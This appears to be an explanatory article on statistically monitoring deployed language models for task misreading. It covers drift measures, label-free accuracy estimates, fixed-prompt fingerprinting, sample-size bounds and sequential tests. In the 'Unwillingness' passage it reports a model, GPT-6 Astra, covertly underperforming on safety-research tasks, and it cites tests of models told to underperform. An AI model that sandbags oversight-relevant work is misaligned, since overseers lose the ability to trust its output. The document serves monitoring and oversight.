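# Detecting when a deployed language model starts to misread its task

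## What it means for a model to misread its task, and where that can be seen

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies use these models for routine office work such as sorting mail, pulling figures out of invoices and drafting replies. The model is usually part of a *pipeline*, a fixed chain of software steps in which people or other programs act on its output. The model can begin to follow a different rule from the one its operator intended. When it does, the software keeps running and the output is still fluent and in the right format, but it is wrong on some inputs.

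Detecting a misread task is part of post-deployment monitoring, which *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines broadly as any measurement of an AI system once it is in at least partial working operation. The report, written for NIST, the US standards agency, divides monitoring into six categories, and misreading falls under the one with the question "Does the system continue to work as intended?" This is hard to answer because checking an output against what was intended requires someone to supply the correct answer, and in live use correct answers often come late, are expensive or never come.

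### A ticket sorter that slides

Suppose an internet provider's customers send in 1,000 support tickets a day. A model labels each ticket "urgent" or "normal", and the urgent ones go to an on-call engineer. The model is told to mark a ticket urgent if the sender has lost service, but it gradually starts marking tickets urgent if the sender sounds upset.

| Ticket | Rule: sender has lost service | Rule: sender sounds upset |
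|---|---|---|
| "Good morning, our office has had no connection since seven. Could someone look into it today? Many thanks." | urgent | normal |
| "You have billed me twice AGAIN. This is a disgrace and I want to speak to a manager." | normal | urgent |
| "The whole shop is offline and I'm losing money by the minute!!" | urgent | urgent |

Outages upset people, so the two rules agree on a good many tickets. The shop's ticket is therefore useless as evidence, since a model following either rule marks it urgent. The polite office and the double-billed customer are *discriminating cases*: inputs on which two readings of the task require different outputs. The distinction matters for anyone who checks the work. A *checked case* is an input whose output somebody has compared with a trusted correct answer, and a hundred checked cases like the shop's would give a perfect record to a model that had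 switched rules entirely. (A count of urgent tickets may not help either, because the two kinds of mistake offset each other.)

Let *f(x)* be the label the operator wants for ticket *x*, and *g(x)* the label the model's own rule gives. The discriminating cases are the set *D* of tickets for which *f(x)* ≠ *g(x)*. If the model applies *g* without mistakes, its error rate is the share of incoming tickets that fall in *D*. That share depends on what customers send as well as on the model. A misreading can do almost no harm for a year, until a price rise brings in many angry letters about bills that fall in *D*.

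### Reading and understanding

The *task* is what the operator wants done. The model's *reading* of the task is the rule *g* that its outputs in effect follow, whatever its instructions are. Here, "understanding" refers only to something testable, namely which rule the model follows in cases where the possible rules diverge. This definition leaves open whether anything inside the model counts as understanding in a fuller sense.

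The standard example is a game-playing agent, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), that earned its reward by collecting a coin. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) retells the case, the coin usually lay at the end of the level, and when it lay somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end anyway. Until then, going to the end of the level had also meant collecting the coin. The agent was still as good at getting through levels as before. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) makes this part of its definition, which requires that the model have the capabilities the intended goal requires but behave in a way that fits some other goal.

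Unlike the coin agent, which had only rewards to learn from, the ticket sorter has its task in front of it in plain words. Even so, a model may act on its surroundings rather than on the written task, on the evidence of *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took half-finished jobs from a simulated household, a simulated science lab and a mock web shop, replaced the task description with "xxxx", and told five models that they could ask for clarification. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol acted anyway in 81% of its responses in the household, 37% in the lab and 95% in the shop. In the household, it acted in 99.7% of responses where recent events suggested an obvious next step, and in 28.9% where a real choice was still open.

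Liu and colleagues offer a possible explanation based on how models are trained. Suppose a recorded demonstration shows somebody carrying a book to a shelf and putting it there. A model can predict the last action by checking the task or by continuing the obvious sequence, and training on the recording rewards both equally. They also trained a small model, with 8 billion parameters, on demonstrations that restated the task before each action. In one run it correctly wrote that two cellphones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. This is only one case, but it makes asking a model what its instructions are look like a weak test for misreading.

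Instructions also leave gaps. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. "Has lost service", for example, doesn't settle whether to include a customer whose connection has become extremely slow. If the operator has a firm view on that customer but never wrote it down, a model that decides otherwise is misreading the task without breaking any instruction. If the operator has no view, neither decision is a misreading. Models fill such gaps surprisingly well. Testing 60 requirements across three tasks, Yang and colleagues found that models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time in 41.1% of cases. But when models keep guessing an operator's wishes correctly, the operator has no reason to write them down.

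### Four causes of worse output

If the sorter's labels have got worse, the model may be misreading its task. It may also be unable to do the work, or it may understand the task and be able to do it but still not do it properly. Or the company may have changed what it counts as urgent. Engineers confuse these explanations. According to *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025), when a model settles on one interpretation of an ambiguous prompt, people often attribute the resulting errors to bad reasoning.

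**Inability** means that the model follows the right rule but makes mistakes in applying it, such as missing an outage that the customer mentions in the ninth paragraph. Such errors should affect polite and angry customers alike, whereas errors from a misreading fall in *D*. A single score can hide the difference. Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, had models copy a meaningless text while replacing certain words according to a list of rules. His earlier measure checked only the words that a rule covered. It did not distinguish a model that had lost its place in the text from one that had botched a replacement, and it missed changes to words that no rule covered. Among GPT-4o mini's answers that kept their line structure, 66% of those with such changes had every rule-covered word right. An operator who checks only the tickets of customers with real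 outages would similarly miss the double-billed customer whose ticket was sent to the on-call engineer.

**Unwillingness** covers a model that could follow the intended rule but holds back or takes a shortcut that makes the work look done. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the hidden grading items on coding tasks framed as safety research and about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*). The paired tasks had the same technical content and differed only in names, comments and documentation, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 (*OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*), so inability does not explain the gap. When OpenAI excluded every run whose written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt, the gap shrank from 6 percentage points to 0.75.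 Without the written reasoning, the same scores could also have come from a model that thought the safety tasks were smaller than they were.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tests language models with a method psychologists use to detect faked memory loss. A person who doesn't know the answers to two-choice questions scores about 50%, so a person who scores well below that must know the right answers and be avoiding them. The small models in that study, when told to underperform, mostly favoured one answer position instead, so the method didn't detect them. In the ticket sorter's case, a model that faithfully follows the upset rule would also score far below chance on the discriminating tickets, because it gets every label wrong without trying to avoid the right one. A below-chance score there is evidence against random guessing, but it doesn't show whether the model is misreading the task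 or unwilling to do it.

**A changed requirement** differs from the other cases because the model has done nothing new. For example, the provider might decide in March that slow connections also count as urgent, but nobody updates the prompt. Statisticians call a change in the correct answer for a given input *real drift*, and a change in the mix of inputs *virtual drift* (*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, 2023). (*Drift* by itself means any change over time in inputs, outputs or the relation between them, and it need not be a decline.) A requirement can also change gradually, without people being fully aware of it. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) reports that people who grade model outputs revise their idea of a good output as they go, which it calls "criteria drift". In the notation above, *f* has changed and *g* has not, but this month's checked cases look just as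 they would if *g* had changed and *f* had not. Old checked cases with their old labels can distinguish the two, because a model whose rule is unchanged still scores well on last year's tickets by last year's standard.

Published estimates of how much bad output comes from misreading vary widely, and neither of the two described here is a usable prior for a ticket sorter. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) classifies 170 failed runs of AI agents by the first error from which the run never recovered. About 13 runs fall under misreading the user's goal, compared with about 41 under ignoring directions or an agreed plan and 21 under requests that lacked needed information. Even the 13 are uncertain, because the paper defines the category in one passage as misinterpreting the goal and in another as forming a wrong plan from a correctly understood goal. *What Can One Sentence Fix?*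 (2026) attributes 47% and 50% of the failing instructions for two robot-control models to task misunderstanding, typically of a relative position, which the robot took from the camera image instead of from the table. These shares depend on a convention that counts reaching for the wrong object as misunderstanding if the instruction named the object by its relative position, and as a failure of perception if it named the object directly.

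### Where a change can enter

A sorter that worked last month can go wrong through the served model, the harness, the accumulated context or the inputs.

The **served model** is whatever the provider runs behind the name that the operator's software calls. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned identifiers, but only two publish a central list of which dated version each general name currently stands for. DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive model versions since May 2024. A dated name is better, though *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that the configuration behind even a dated name may change while the provider still treats it as the same model. Unstated requirements are the most likely to break when the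 model changes. In tests by Yang and colleagues, large regressions after a model update were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. In the example, the old version ignored the customer's tone without being told to, but a new version might not.

The **harness** is the software around the model: its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every input), tools, memory, caching and settings. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the word for all code, configuration and logic that is not the model, while *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) reserves it for systems in which the model acts, observes the result and acts again. The ticket sorter answers once per ticket and stops, so only the broader definition covers it. The sorter could start to misread its task just because somebody at the provider added the line "be attentive to frustrated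 customers" to a prompt it shares with the program that drafts replies.

**Accumulated context** is the text that builds up in the model's input as it works, including its own earlier answers. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gives the example of a stock-keeping assistant that is told at turn 7 that warehouse B has received 40 crates of a part, and is asked at turn 8 how many crates the warehouse now holds. The transcript contains all the assistant's previous answers, with nothing to mark which are wrong. After one early mistake, every later reply can read well and be consistent with the wrong total. A sorter builds up this kind of history if it works through the day's queue in a single conversation, but not if it starts afresh with each ticket.

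When the **inputs** change, the model's rule may stay the same. The price rise fills the queue with angry letters about bills, so more tickets fall in *D*, and a misreading that was there from the first day becomes visible. To the operator, the model seems to have just started misreading its task. The coin agent gave the same impression when the coin was no longer at the end of the level.

### Three kinds of feedback

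Feedback could in principle reveal that a model is misreading its task, but "feedback" can mean several different arrangements. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) classifies feedback loops in automated decision-making by which part of the system the outcome later affects, and the same principle works for language models.

Some signals, such as complaints, corrections by staff and results on checked cases, reach **operators**. They don't change the model until a person acts on them. Rao and colleagues list feedback between people and AI systems among the under-researched parts of monitoring, and one participant in the agency's workshops called it something "we're not thinking about enough". Complaints may also miss some errors. In the ticket example, the polite office whose ticket the sorter wrongly marked normal is also the customer least likely to complain.

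Other signals go into **training or tuning**, which changes the model or its prompt. Suppose the provider tunes the sorter on corrections made by its support staff, who often move angry customers up the queue to get rid of them. Tuning then teaches the sorter to prioritize upset customers. Worse, if the same corrections serve as the trusted answers for checked cases, the sorter's score rises as it moves away from the task.

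Finally, a model's outputs can return to it as **context**, without any retraining or human decision. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes, and that this was true even of larger models when they answered without first writing out their reasoning. An error message in the transcript may not help. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models after showing them that one of their own software calls had failed. They wrote the identical call again on 19% of items, compared with 0% before the failure. A ticket sorter has this kind of loop if its harness pastes yesterday's labels into today's prompt as examples. An angry letter about a bill that was wrongly marked urgent on Monday then becomes an example in Tuesday's prompt.

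## What output statistics can establish without correct answers

The easiest way to monitor the ticket sorter is to track statistics of its outputs. An *output statistic* is a number that an operator computes from a model's outputs without knowing the right answers, such as their average length or the share of tickets marked urgent. The operator can compute these numbers from existing logs without anyone reading a ticket. A change in an output statistic can show that something has happened, but it doesn't establish whether the labels are right, as a little algebra can demonstrate.

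### What the log contains

Let *P(x)* be the mix of tickets that customers send, and let *P(output | x)* be how often the model gives each label to a ticket *x*. (Models choose words partly at random, so the same ticket can get different labels on different runs.) Multiplied together, they describe everything in the log:

*P(x, output) = P(x) · P(output | x)*

Adding this up over all tickets gives the overall share of each label. Accuracy requires another factor, *P(correct | x)*, which is the probability that a given label is the correct one for ticket *x*:

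*accuracy = Σ P(x) · P(output | x) · P(correct = output | x)*

The sum runs over all tickets and labels, but the log doesn't contain *P(correct | x)*. If the company changed its definition of an urgent ticket, the sorter's accuracy would change without changing any output statistic.

Research on drift uses a similar split, with the correct answer *y* in place of the output. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, write *P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)*. Virtual drift changes only *P(x)*, real drift changes only *P(y | x)*, and a mixture changes both. They note that without correct answers, only virtual drift and mixtures are detectable, and even in a mixture the detector responds to the inputs. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that detectors of this kind rely on the assumption that inputs and correct answers often change together. They miss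 a change in the correct answers if the inputs stay the same.

This research is mostly about fixed models in a changing world. A sorter that starts to misread its task is the opposite case, because *P(output | x)* changes while customers write as they always did and "urgent" still means lost service. The change leaves traces in the log, so an operator could in principle detect it, but the usual statistics discard most of the relevant information.

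### How to put a number on a change

Some output statistics are simple averages, such as the average number of words in a reply and the refusal rate, which is the share of requests that the model declines. For a sorter that answers in one word and rarely refuses, the natural statistic is the *label share*, the fraction of tickets that get each label.

An operator compares this week's label shares with a *baseline*, an earlier period that serves as the standard. The *total variation distance* reduces the comparison to one number by adding up the absolute changes in all the shares and halving the sum:

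*TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|*

The total variation distance between two label distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no labels in common. Suppose the sorter marked 20% of tickets urgent and 80% normal in the baseline week, and 35% urgent and 65% normal this week. The distance is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15. If the tickets were the same in both weeks, the sorter must have changed the labels of at least 15% of them. It could have changed many more, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

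The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is another measure of how much two distributions differ. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, using logarithms of the ratios of their probabilities. With base-2 logarithms it also runs from 0 to 1, and it is about 0.02 for the two weeks above.

Neither scale has a threshold at which an operator should start to worry. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 50 times to name the best album ever. At one setting it chose *The Dark Side of the Moon* 90% of the time, but when the prompt said the user was American, it chose *Abbey Road* 64% of the time. The total variation distance is large, at 0.54, but neither answer is a mistake. They point out that the size of a divergence doesn't determine whether the change is desirable.

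With free text, somebody must also decide which outputs count as the same answer. In another test, the model had to classify a borrower who was a medium risk under the rules in the prompt. With one wording of the question, the model began some replies with "High risk" and corrected itself a few lines later. A program that records the first label would count those replies as errors, even though they all ended with the right answer.

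For longer texts, operators often use *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to passages so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. In *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023) describe one way to turn these into a drift score. (Most of them worked for Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring software.) They group the baseline texts into clusters and record the share in each, then assign every new text to the nearest cluster. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the old shares and the new ones. Using more clusters made the score more sensitive, but the benefit levelled off between 6 and 10 clusters. If the internet provider computed this score on incoming tickets, it would go up when a price rise led many customers to write about their bills, but it wouldn't change if the sorter changed its rule while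 customers kept writing the same letters.

### A steady urgent rate with 240 mistakes

Take a day with 1,000 tickets, 200 of them from customers who have lost service. A sorter that follows the intended rule marks those 200 urgent. Suppose that 200 customers sound upset, and that 80 of these have also lost service. If the sorter slips to the upset rule, the day looks like this:

| | Model marks urgent | Model marks normal | Total |
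|---|---|---|---|
| Customer has lost service | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Customer has not lost service | 120 | 680 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The urgent rate is 20% under either rule, so the total variation distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence are both 0. But 240 labels are wrong, and 60% of the customers without service are waiting in the normal queue.

Suppose *a* tickets should be urgent, the model marks *b* urgent, and *c* tickets are in both groups. The number of wrong labels is then *a + b − 2c*. The operator knows *b* from the urgent rate and may be able to estimate *a* from experience, but can't work out *c* from the label shares. If *a* and *b* are both 200 out of 1,000 tickets a day, *c* can be anything from 0 to 200, so the model could make anywhere from 0 to 400 mistakes a day while its urgent rate stays at 20%.

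In practice, the two rules would rarely mark exactly the same number of tickets urgent. Suppose the upset rule marks 230 tickets urgent and the overlap is still 80. The urgent rate then rises by 3 percentage points, which an operator could easily attribute to a day with more urgent tickets than usual, even though 270 labels are wrong.

Now suppose that the sorter follows the intended rule, and a cable fault means that 350 of the day's 1,000 tickets come from customers without service. The urgent rate rises to 35% and the total variation distance is 0.15, as in the worked example. An alarm set at 0.10 would go off even though every label is correct. The same alarm would miss the day when the sorter puts tickets from 120 customers without service in the wrong queue.

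Breaking down the total by whether customers have lost service makes the change much easier to detect. When the sorter starts to misread its task, the share marked urgent falls from 100% to 40% among customers without service and rises from 0% to 15% among everyone else. To compute these shares, though, the operator has to know which customers have lost service, which is what the sorter was supposed to work out. Searching the tickets for phrases like "no connection" is an easy but unreliable way to find out, and it may be good enough for this purpose.

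### Why a cleverer statistic doesn't solve the problem

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no formula can, in general, recover the accuracy from the same log. In the paper's setting, someone has a classifier, labelled examples from an earlier period and unlabelled examples from the present, and wants to know the classifier's current accuracy. Without further assumptions, the data determine that accuracy only if they also determine *P(correct | x)* for the present inputs.

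Suppose the provider may have decided last week that upset customers come first. The log contains the same 1,000 tickets and the same 1,000 labels whether or not that happened. The slipped sorter is 76% accurate if the old definition of "urgent" still holds and 100% accurate if the new one does. A formula that estimates accuracy from only the log and last month's labelled tickets must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one of them. The same argument applies whenever two different sets of correct answers fit the available data. The two sets must disagree about some inputs, so some possible classifier would score better under one set than under the other.

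This result rules out only a method that works no matter what has changed, and operators usually know something about what has changed. Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but each input keeps its correct answer. The operator can then reweight old labelled tickets to match the new mix, as long as the old tickets include every kind that is now coming in. Under *label shift*, the proportions of the classes change but the tickets within each class look the same as before, and the operator can make a similar correction. The cable fault is roughly a label shift, since more people have lost service but they write about it in much the same way.

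These corrections assume that the model hasn't changed. Garg and colleagues hold the classifier fixed, but a sorter that has started to misread its task is in effect a new classifier, so the old sorter's results on the labelled tickets no longer apply. If the definition of "urgent" hasn't changed, the operator can get a fair estimate of accuracy by running the current sorter on those tickets, but this relies on correct answers.

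More recent work on monitoring without labels depends on similar assumptions. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method designed to raise an alarm for harmful changes in the inputs and ignore harmless ones. D3M samples alternative classifiers that are about as plausible as the deployed one given the training data, and measures how often they disagree with it on new inputs. It treats such disagreement as a sign that the training data didn't settle the answer, and raises an alarm if the classifiers disagree much more than they did on familiar data.

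D3M often detects real declines in performance. It detected the decline 99% of the time with batches of 50 lymph-node images affected by differences between hospitals, but only 25% of the time with batches of 20 heart-disease records, and the latter figure varied widely between runs. It raised few false alarms on several years of hospital admissions, over which a mortality model's performance barely changed. But the proof that it detects real declines assumes that the correct answer to any given input is the same as in training, and the method compares new inputs against a deployed model that doesn't change. It also requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its ticket sorter from a provider doesn't have.

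### The case for cheap statistics

People who build monitors know that a shift in output statistics doesn't prove a decline in performance, but they still have good reasons to compute them. One reason is speed, since the urgent rate is available the same afternoon, without waiting for correct labels. Gupta and colleagues argue that where feedback is slow, a shift in the data can be an early sign of trouble, which gives a company time to hand work over to people.

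Output statistics can also cover more of a model's traffic than grading does. Many companies have a second language model grade the outputs of the first. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) point out in *Entropy Sentinel* that the cost grows with traffic, so companies grade a small portion and leave the rest unmonitored. They instead use probabilities that the model already produces. Before each word or piece of a word, a model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations, and many providers will return the highest of these. *Entropy* measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is close to 0 when one continuation has nearly all the probability, and higher when several are about equally likely.

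Memoli Buffa and Del Corro summarised the entropy of each answer in a few numbers, trained a small program to predict from them whether the answer was right, and averaged its predictions over a set of questions. With labelled answers from two mathematics benchmarks, one easy and one hard, they estimated the accuracy of nine small models on eight other sets of mathematics and science questions. The average error ranged from 3 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model. Predictions for individual answers were much less reliable, but the noise averaged out over a set.

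An even simpler method, Garg and colleagues' *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), did better overall. It uses labelled data to set a threshold on the model's confidence, then estimates accuracy as the share of new outputs above that threshold. In Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's comparison, the best version of ATC had a median error of 8 points, against 13 for their own more flexible method. Garg and colleagues found that ATC's errors were largest when the new data contained subpopulations that the old data lacked.

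The results were less consistent for real chat requests, where the target was a score from another model, GPT-5.4-Mini. The entropy estimates followed the scores closely for four of the nine models, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.91. For the other five, the correlation was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Answer length, which is even easier to measure, was a weak predictor for every model but one.

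*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) covers 316 prediction tasks and finds that the distribution of a model's predictions on unlabelled data carries substantial information about how well the model suits a task. *Operadic consistency* (2026) predicts a model's accuracy from the consistency of its answers to questions that take several steps. A line fitted to eleven models of known accuracy predicted the accuracy of a twelfth to within about 3 percentage points on average.

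These are good results, and the impossibility proof is not a reason to dismiss them, but they probably depend on why the models were wrong. A model that can't solve a hard mathematics question tends to be unsure, and may give a different answer if asked again. A model that has misread its task may be confident and consistent. For example, a sorter that has switched to the upset rule may label the double-billed customer "urgent" with 99% probability on every run. Results on benchmarks full of hard questions are therefore weak evidence about a model that is confidently following the wrong rule. Some quality scores even move in the wrong direction. Şenol found that coherence and stability rose while accuracy fell.

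Rewording a prompt can change the entropy of the outputs without changing what the model can do, so Memoli Buffa and Del Corro advise retraining the estimator whenever the serving configuration changes. A reworded prompt can also cause the model to misread its task, and the estimator is then out of date just when the operator needs it. Retraining it requires new labels or new scores from a model judge.

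Easily computed statistics are most useful as a guide to where to look. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) tests a model that interprets images of tissue. Changes in the images were a useful early warning but didn't always mean worse performance, and an indicator based on the model's confidence followed the decline more directly. If the urgent rate jumps from 20% to 35%, the rate alone can't distinguish an outage from a misreading, but an operator who responds by reading twenty of the urgent tickets will learn about the cable fault within minutes. On the day with 240 mistakes, however, the urgent rate was still 20%, so it would give an operator no reason to read any tickets.

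### Holding the inputs fixed

An operator can remove much of this ambiguity by sending the model the same set of old tickets every day. *P(x)* is then constant, so a cable fault can't set off the alarm, and any change beyond random variation must come from *P(output | x)*, meaning the model or the software around it. The operator can also compare labels ticket by ticket instead of only in total. If the 1,000 tickets in the table were the fixed set, 240 labels would change when the sorter started misreading its task, even though the urgent rate stayed at 20%.

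Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, built a monitor on this principle. It sends a fixed set of prompts several times each, 800 short requests in all, and converts the replies into embeddings. For each prompt it measures how far the new replies are from the baseline replies, then adds up the distances. To test whether the total is larger than chance would produce, it pools the old and new replies, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a split gives a total at least as large. When the evidence accumulated over successive rounds crosses a threshold, the monitor records a change and starts a new baseline.

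In controlled tests, Leshin and colleagues swapped the model for one from another family, upgraded its version, changed the software that ran it, and stored its weights at lower precision. The monitor detected each change in the next round. It took 18 rounds to detect a small reduction in temperature, which controls how random the replies are.

Other methods are cheaper or more sensitive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers sent a model a single token, the unit of text that models process, and recorded the probabilities for a one-token reply. This detected a single step of fine-tuning, which is about the smallest change a provider can make by further training. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that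 doesn't need them. It searches for inputs to which two replies are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model noticeably changes how often each one appears. It costs a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only the output text.

This is arguably too sensitive for detecting a misread task, since one step of fine-tuning might not change the label on any ticket. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged a change at a provider called Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved the model to different hardware after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but it didn't show whether the model was doing anyone's task better or worse.

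Fixed inputs also miss some misreadings. If the sorter was already following the upset rule when the operator recorded the baseline, its labels won't change. Test tickets that go straight to the provider's model bypass the harness, so a new line in the system prompt about frustrated customers doesn't affect them. The operator can fix this by sending the stored tickets through the whole pipeline. A ticket sent in a fresh conversation also won't reveal a mistake that builds up over a long queue. And if 240 labels do flip, the operator can't tell whether the changes are new mistakes or corrections until somebody writes the correct label next to each stored ticket, which makes it a checked case.

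## How many checked cases it takes to see a decline

Checking tickets takes people's time, so an operator wants to check as few as possible, but small samples can mislead. A sorter that is right 80% of the time will, by chance, get 13 or fewer tickets right in about 9% of samples of 20.

### The smallest drop a sample can reveal

Şenol derives a lower limit on the drop that a given number of checked cases can reveal. Suppose the model is right with probability *p₀* before a change and *p₁ = p₀ − δ* after it. The operator checks *n* independent cases and raises an alarm if the share of right answers falls below a threshold *k*. That share has a standard deviation of *σ/√n*, where *σ = √(p(1 − p))* and *p* is *p₀* before the change and *p₁* after it.

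The operator wants a low *false-alarm rate*, meaning that the monitor rarely signals a decline when there is none. If the rate is to be *α*, the threshold has to sit far enough below the old accuracy:

*k = p₀ − z₁₋α · σ₀/√n*

Here *z* comes from the normal curve, and is 1.645 for a false-alarm rate of 5%. The operator also wants to catch a real drop with probability *β*, so the threshold must sit far enough above the new accuracy:

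*k ≥ p₁ + zβ · σ₁/√n*

For an 80% chance of catching the drop, *zβ* is 0.84. Substituting the first line into the second gives the bound:

*δ ≥ (z₁₋α · σ₀ + zβ · σ₁) / √n*

With 80% accuracy and 20 cases, the threshold is about 65%, and accuracy has to fall by about 24 percentage points, to 56%, before the operator has a good chance of noticing. Şenol's cases were successive answers within long conversations, and he considered pooling several conversations at the same turn. Six conversations give 120 cases and reduce the smallest detectable drop to 10 points, and eighteen give 360 cases and reduce it to 5 points.

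The same formula, solved for *n*, tells the internet provider how many tickets to check. For a sorter that normally gets 95% right, with the same 5% and 80%, the numbers are roughly these:

| True drop in accuracy | Checked tickets needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 45 |
| 5 points | 150 |
| 2 points | 820 |
| 1 point | 3,100 |

Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of tickets checked, so detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many tickets. A sorter that switched completely to the upset rule made 240 mistakes in 1,000 tickets, so a couple of dozen checks would probably expose it. Partial misreadings are much harder to find. If the sorter misreads its task on only 4% of tickets, and its accuracy on those falls from 95% to 45%, overall accuracy drops by 2 points. The operator would need to check 820 random tickets to detect that drop, but a dozen from the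 affected group would be enough.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found this dilution when simulating a mild decline confined to one topic, with a strong model's scores used in place of correct answers. A monitor that combined all topics never detected the decline, whether it scored 10%, 20% or 30% of the items. Separate monitors for each topic detected it with the same amounts of scoring. But an operator has to choose the groups in advance, and each extra group adds another chance of a false alarm.

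The bound also assumes that the cases are independent, which tickets often aren't. Fifty customers on the same street may report the same broken cable in nearly the same words, and the sorter will tend to get all fifty right or all fifty wrong. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, uses a standard correction, which multiplies the required number of cases by

*1 + (m − 1) · ICC*

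where *m* is the average size of a cluster and *ICC*, the intra-cluster correlation, measures how alike the results within a cluster are. With ten tickets per outage and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so 550 checked tickets are worth only 100 independent ones. The correction can be large even when the correlation is tiny. For two neighbouring models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala calculated that 432 questions would be enough to tell them apart if the questions were independent. Allowing for the 14 subjects the questions came from raised this to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains.

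### What happens when the operator keeps looking

In practice, operators check a dashboard every day rather than once, and each check can raise a false alarm. If each day's check uses a fresh sample and has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

Li measured how often false alarms occur under the common practice of running a statistical test on a rolling window and repeating it whenever a new observation arrives. The test ran on streams of differences between a model judge's scores and fixed human scores. On streams where nothing changed, it raised a false alarm 75% of the time with one dataset and 67% with another, although its nominal rate was 5%. Where there was a change, the alarm came before it in 16 of 60 runs on the first dataset and 10 of 60 on the second, so a team using this monitor might well mistake its false alarms for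 high sensitivity.

A simple remedy is to divide the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of looks. In Şenol's setting, a monitor that looks after every turn from 34 to 100 looks 67 times, so the permitted rate per look is 0.05/67, or about 0.07%. For independent answers, the detectable drop then rises from 0.24 to 0.38 for one conversation, from 0.10 to 0.15 for six, and from 0.05 to 0.09 for eighteen. Positive dependence between turns raises these figures further.

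Dividing by the number of looks requires knowing that number in advance, but a deployed sorter has no planned end date. Some popular detectors have a related weakness. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) gives the example of ADWIN, which adapts its window length and limits the false-alarm rate within each window, but not over a stream that keeps growing.

*Anytime-valid* tests avoid the problem. Li's version works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with a stake of 1 unit and bets on each checked ticket that the sorter's error rate is above 5%. A right label multiplies the stake by 0.95, and a wrong one multiplies it by 1.95. If the error rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 1.95 = 1, so the game is fair. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 implies that the chance of the stake *ever* reaching 20 in a fair game is at most 1 in 20. The operator can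 check the stake after every ticket, for years, and raise an alarm when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the error rate jumps to 24%, the stake typically reaches 20 in about 25 tickets. Li's betting monitor adjusts the size of its bets as it goes, and it raised false alarms on 3% of streams with no decline, below the 10% allowed.

A test that stays valid when results are checked continuously requires stronger evidence than a test run once. On a benchmark of 12,032 questions, Kotawala found that such a test needed 2.15 times as many cases.

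### A running total of mistakes

The *CUSUM* chart (short for "cumulative sum") is an older tool for the same job. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and people have since used it to monitor surgeons and hospitals, where the outcome of each case is also either good or bad. It keeps a running total that goes up with every mistake, goes down a little with every success, and never goes below zero:

*Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Wₜ)*

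*Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) gives the weights *W*. Let *c₀* be the normal error rate and *c_A* the smallest error rate the operator would find unacceptable. A right answer adds log((1 − *c_A*)/(1 − *c₀*)), which is negative, and a wrong one adds log(*c_A*/*c₀*). Each weight is the logarithm of the ratio of the result's probability at *c_A* to its probability at *c₀*.

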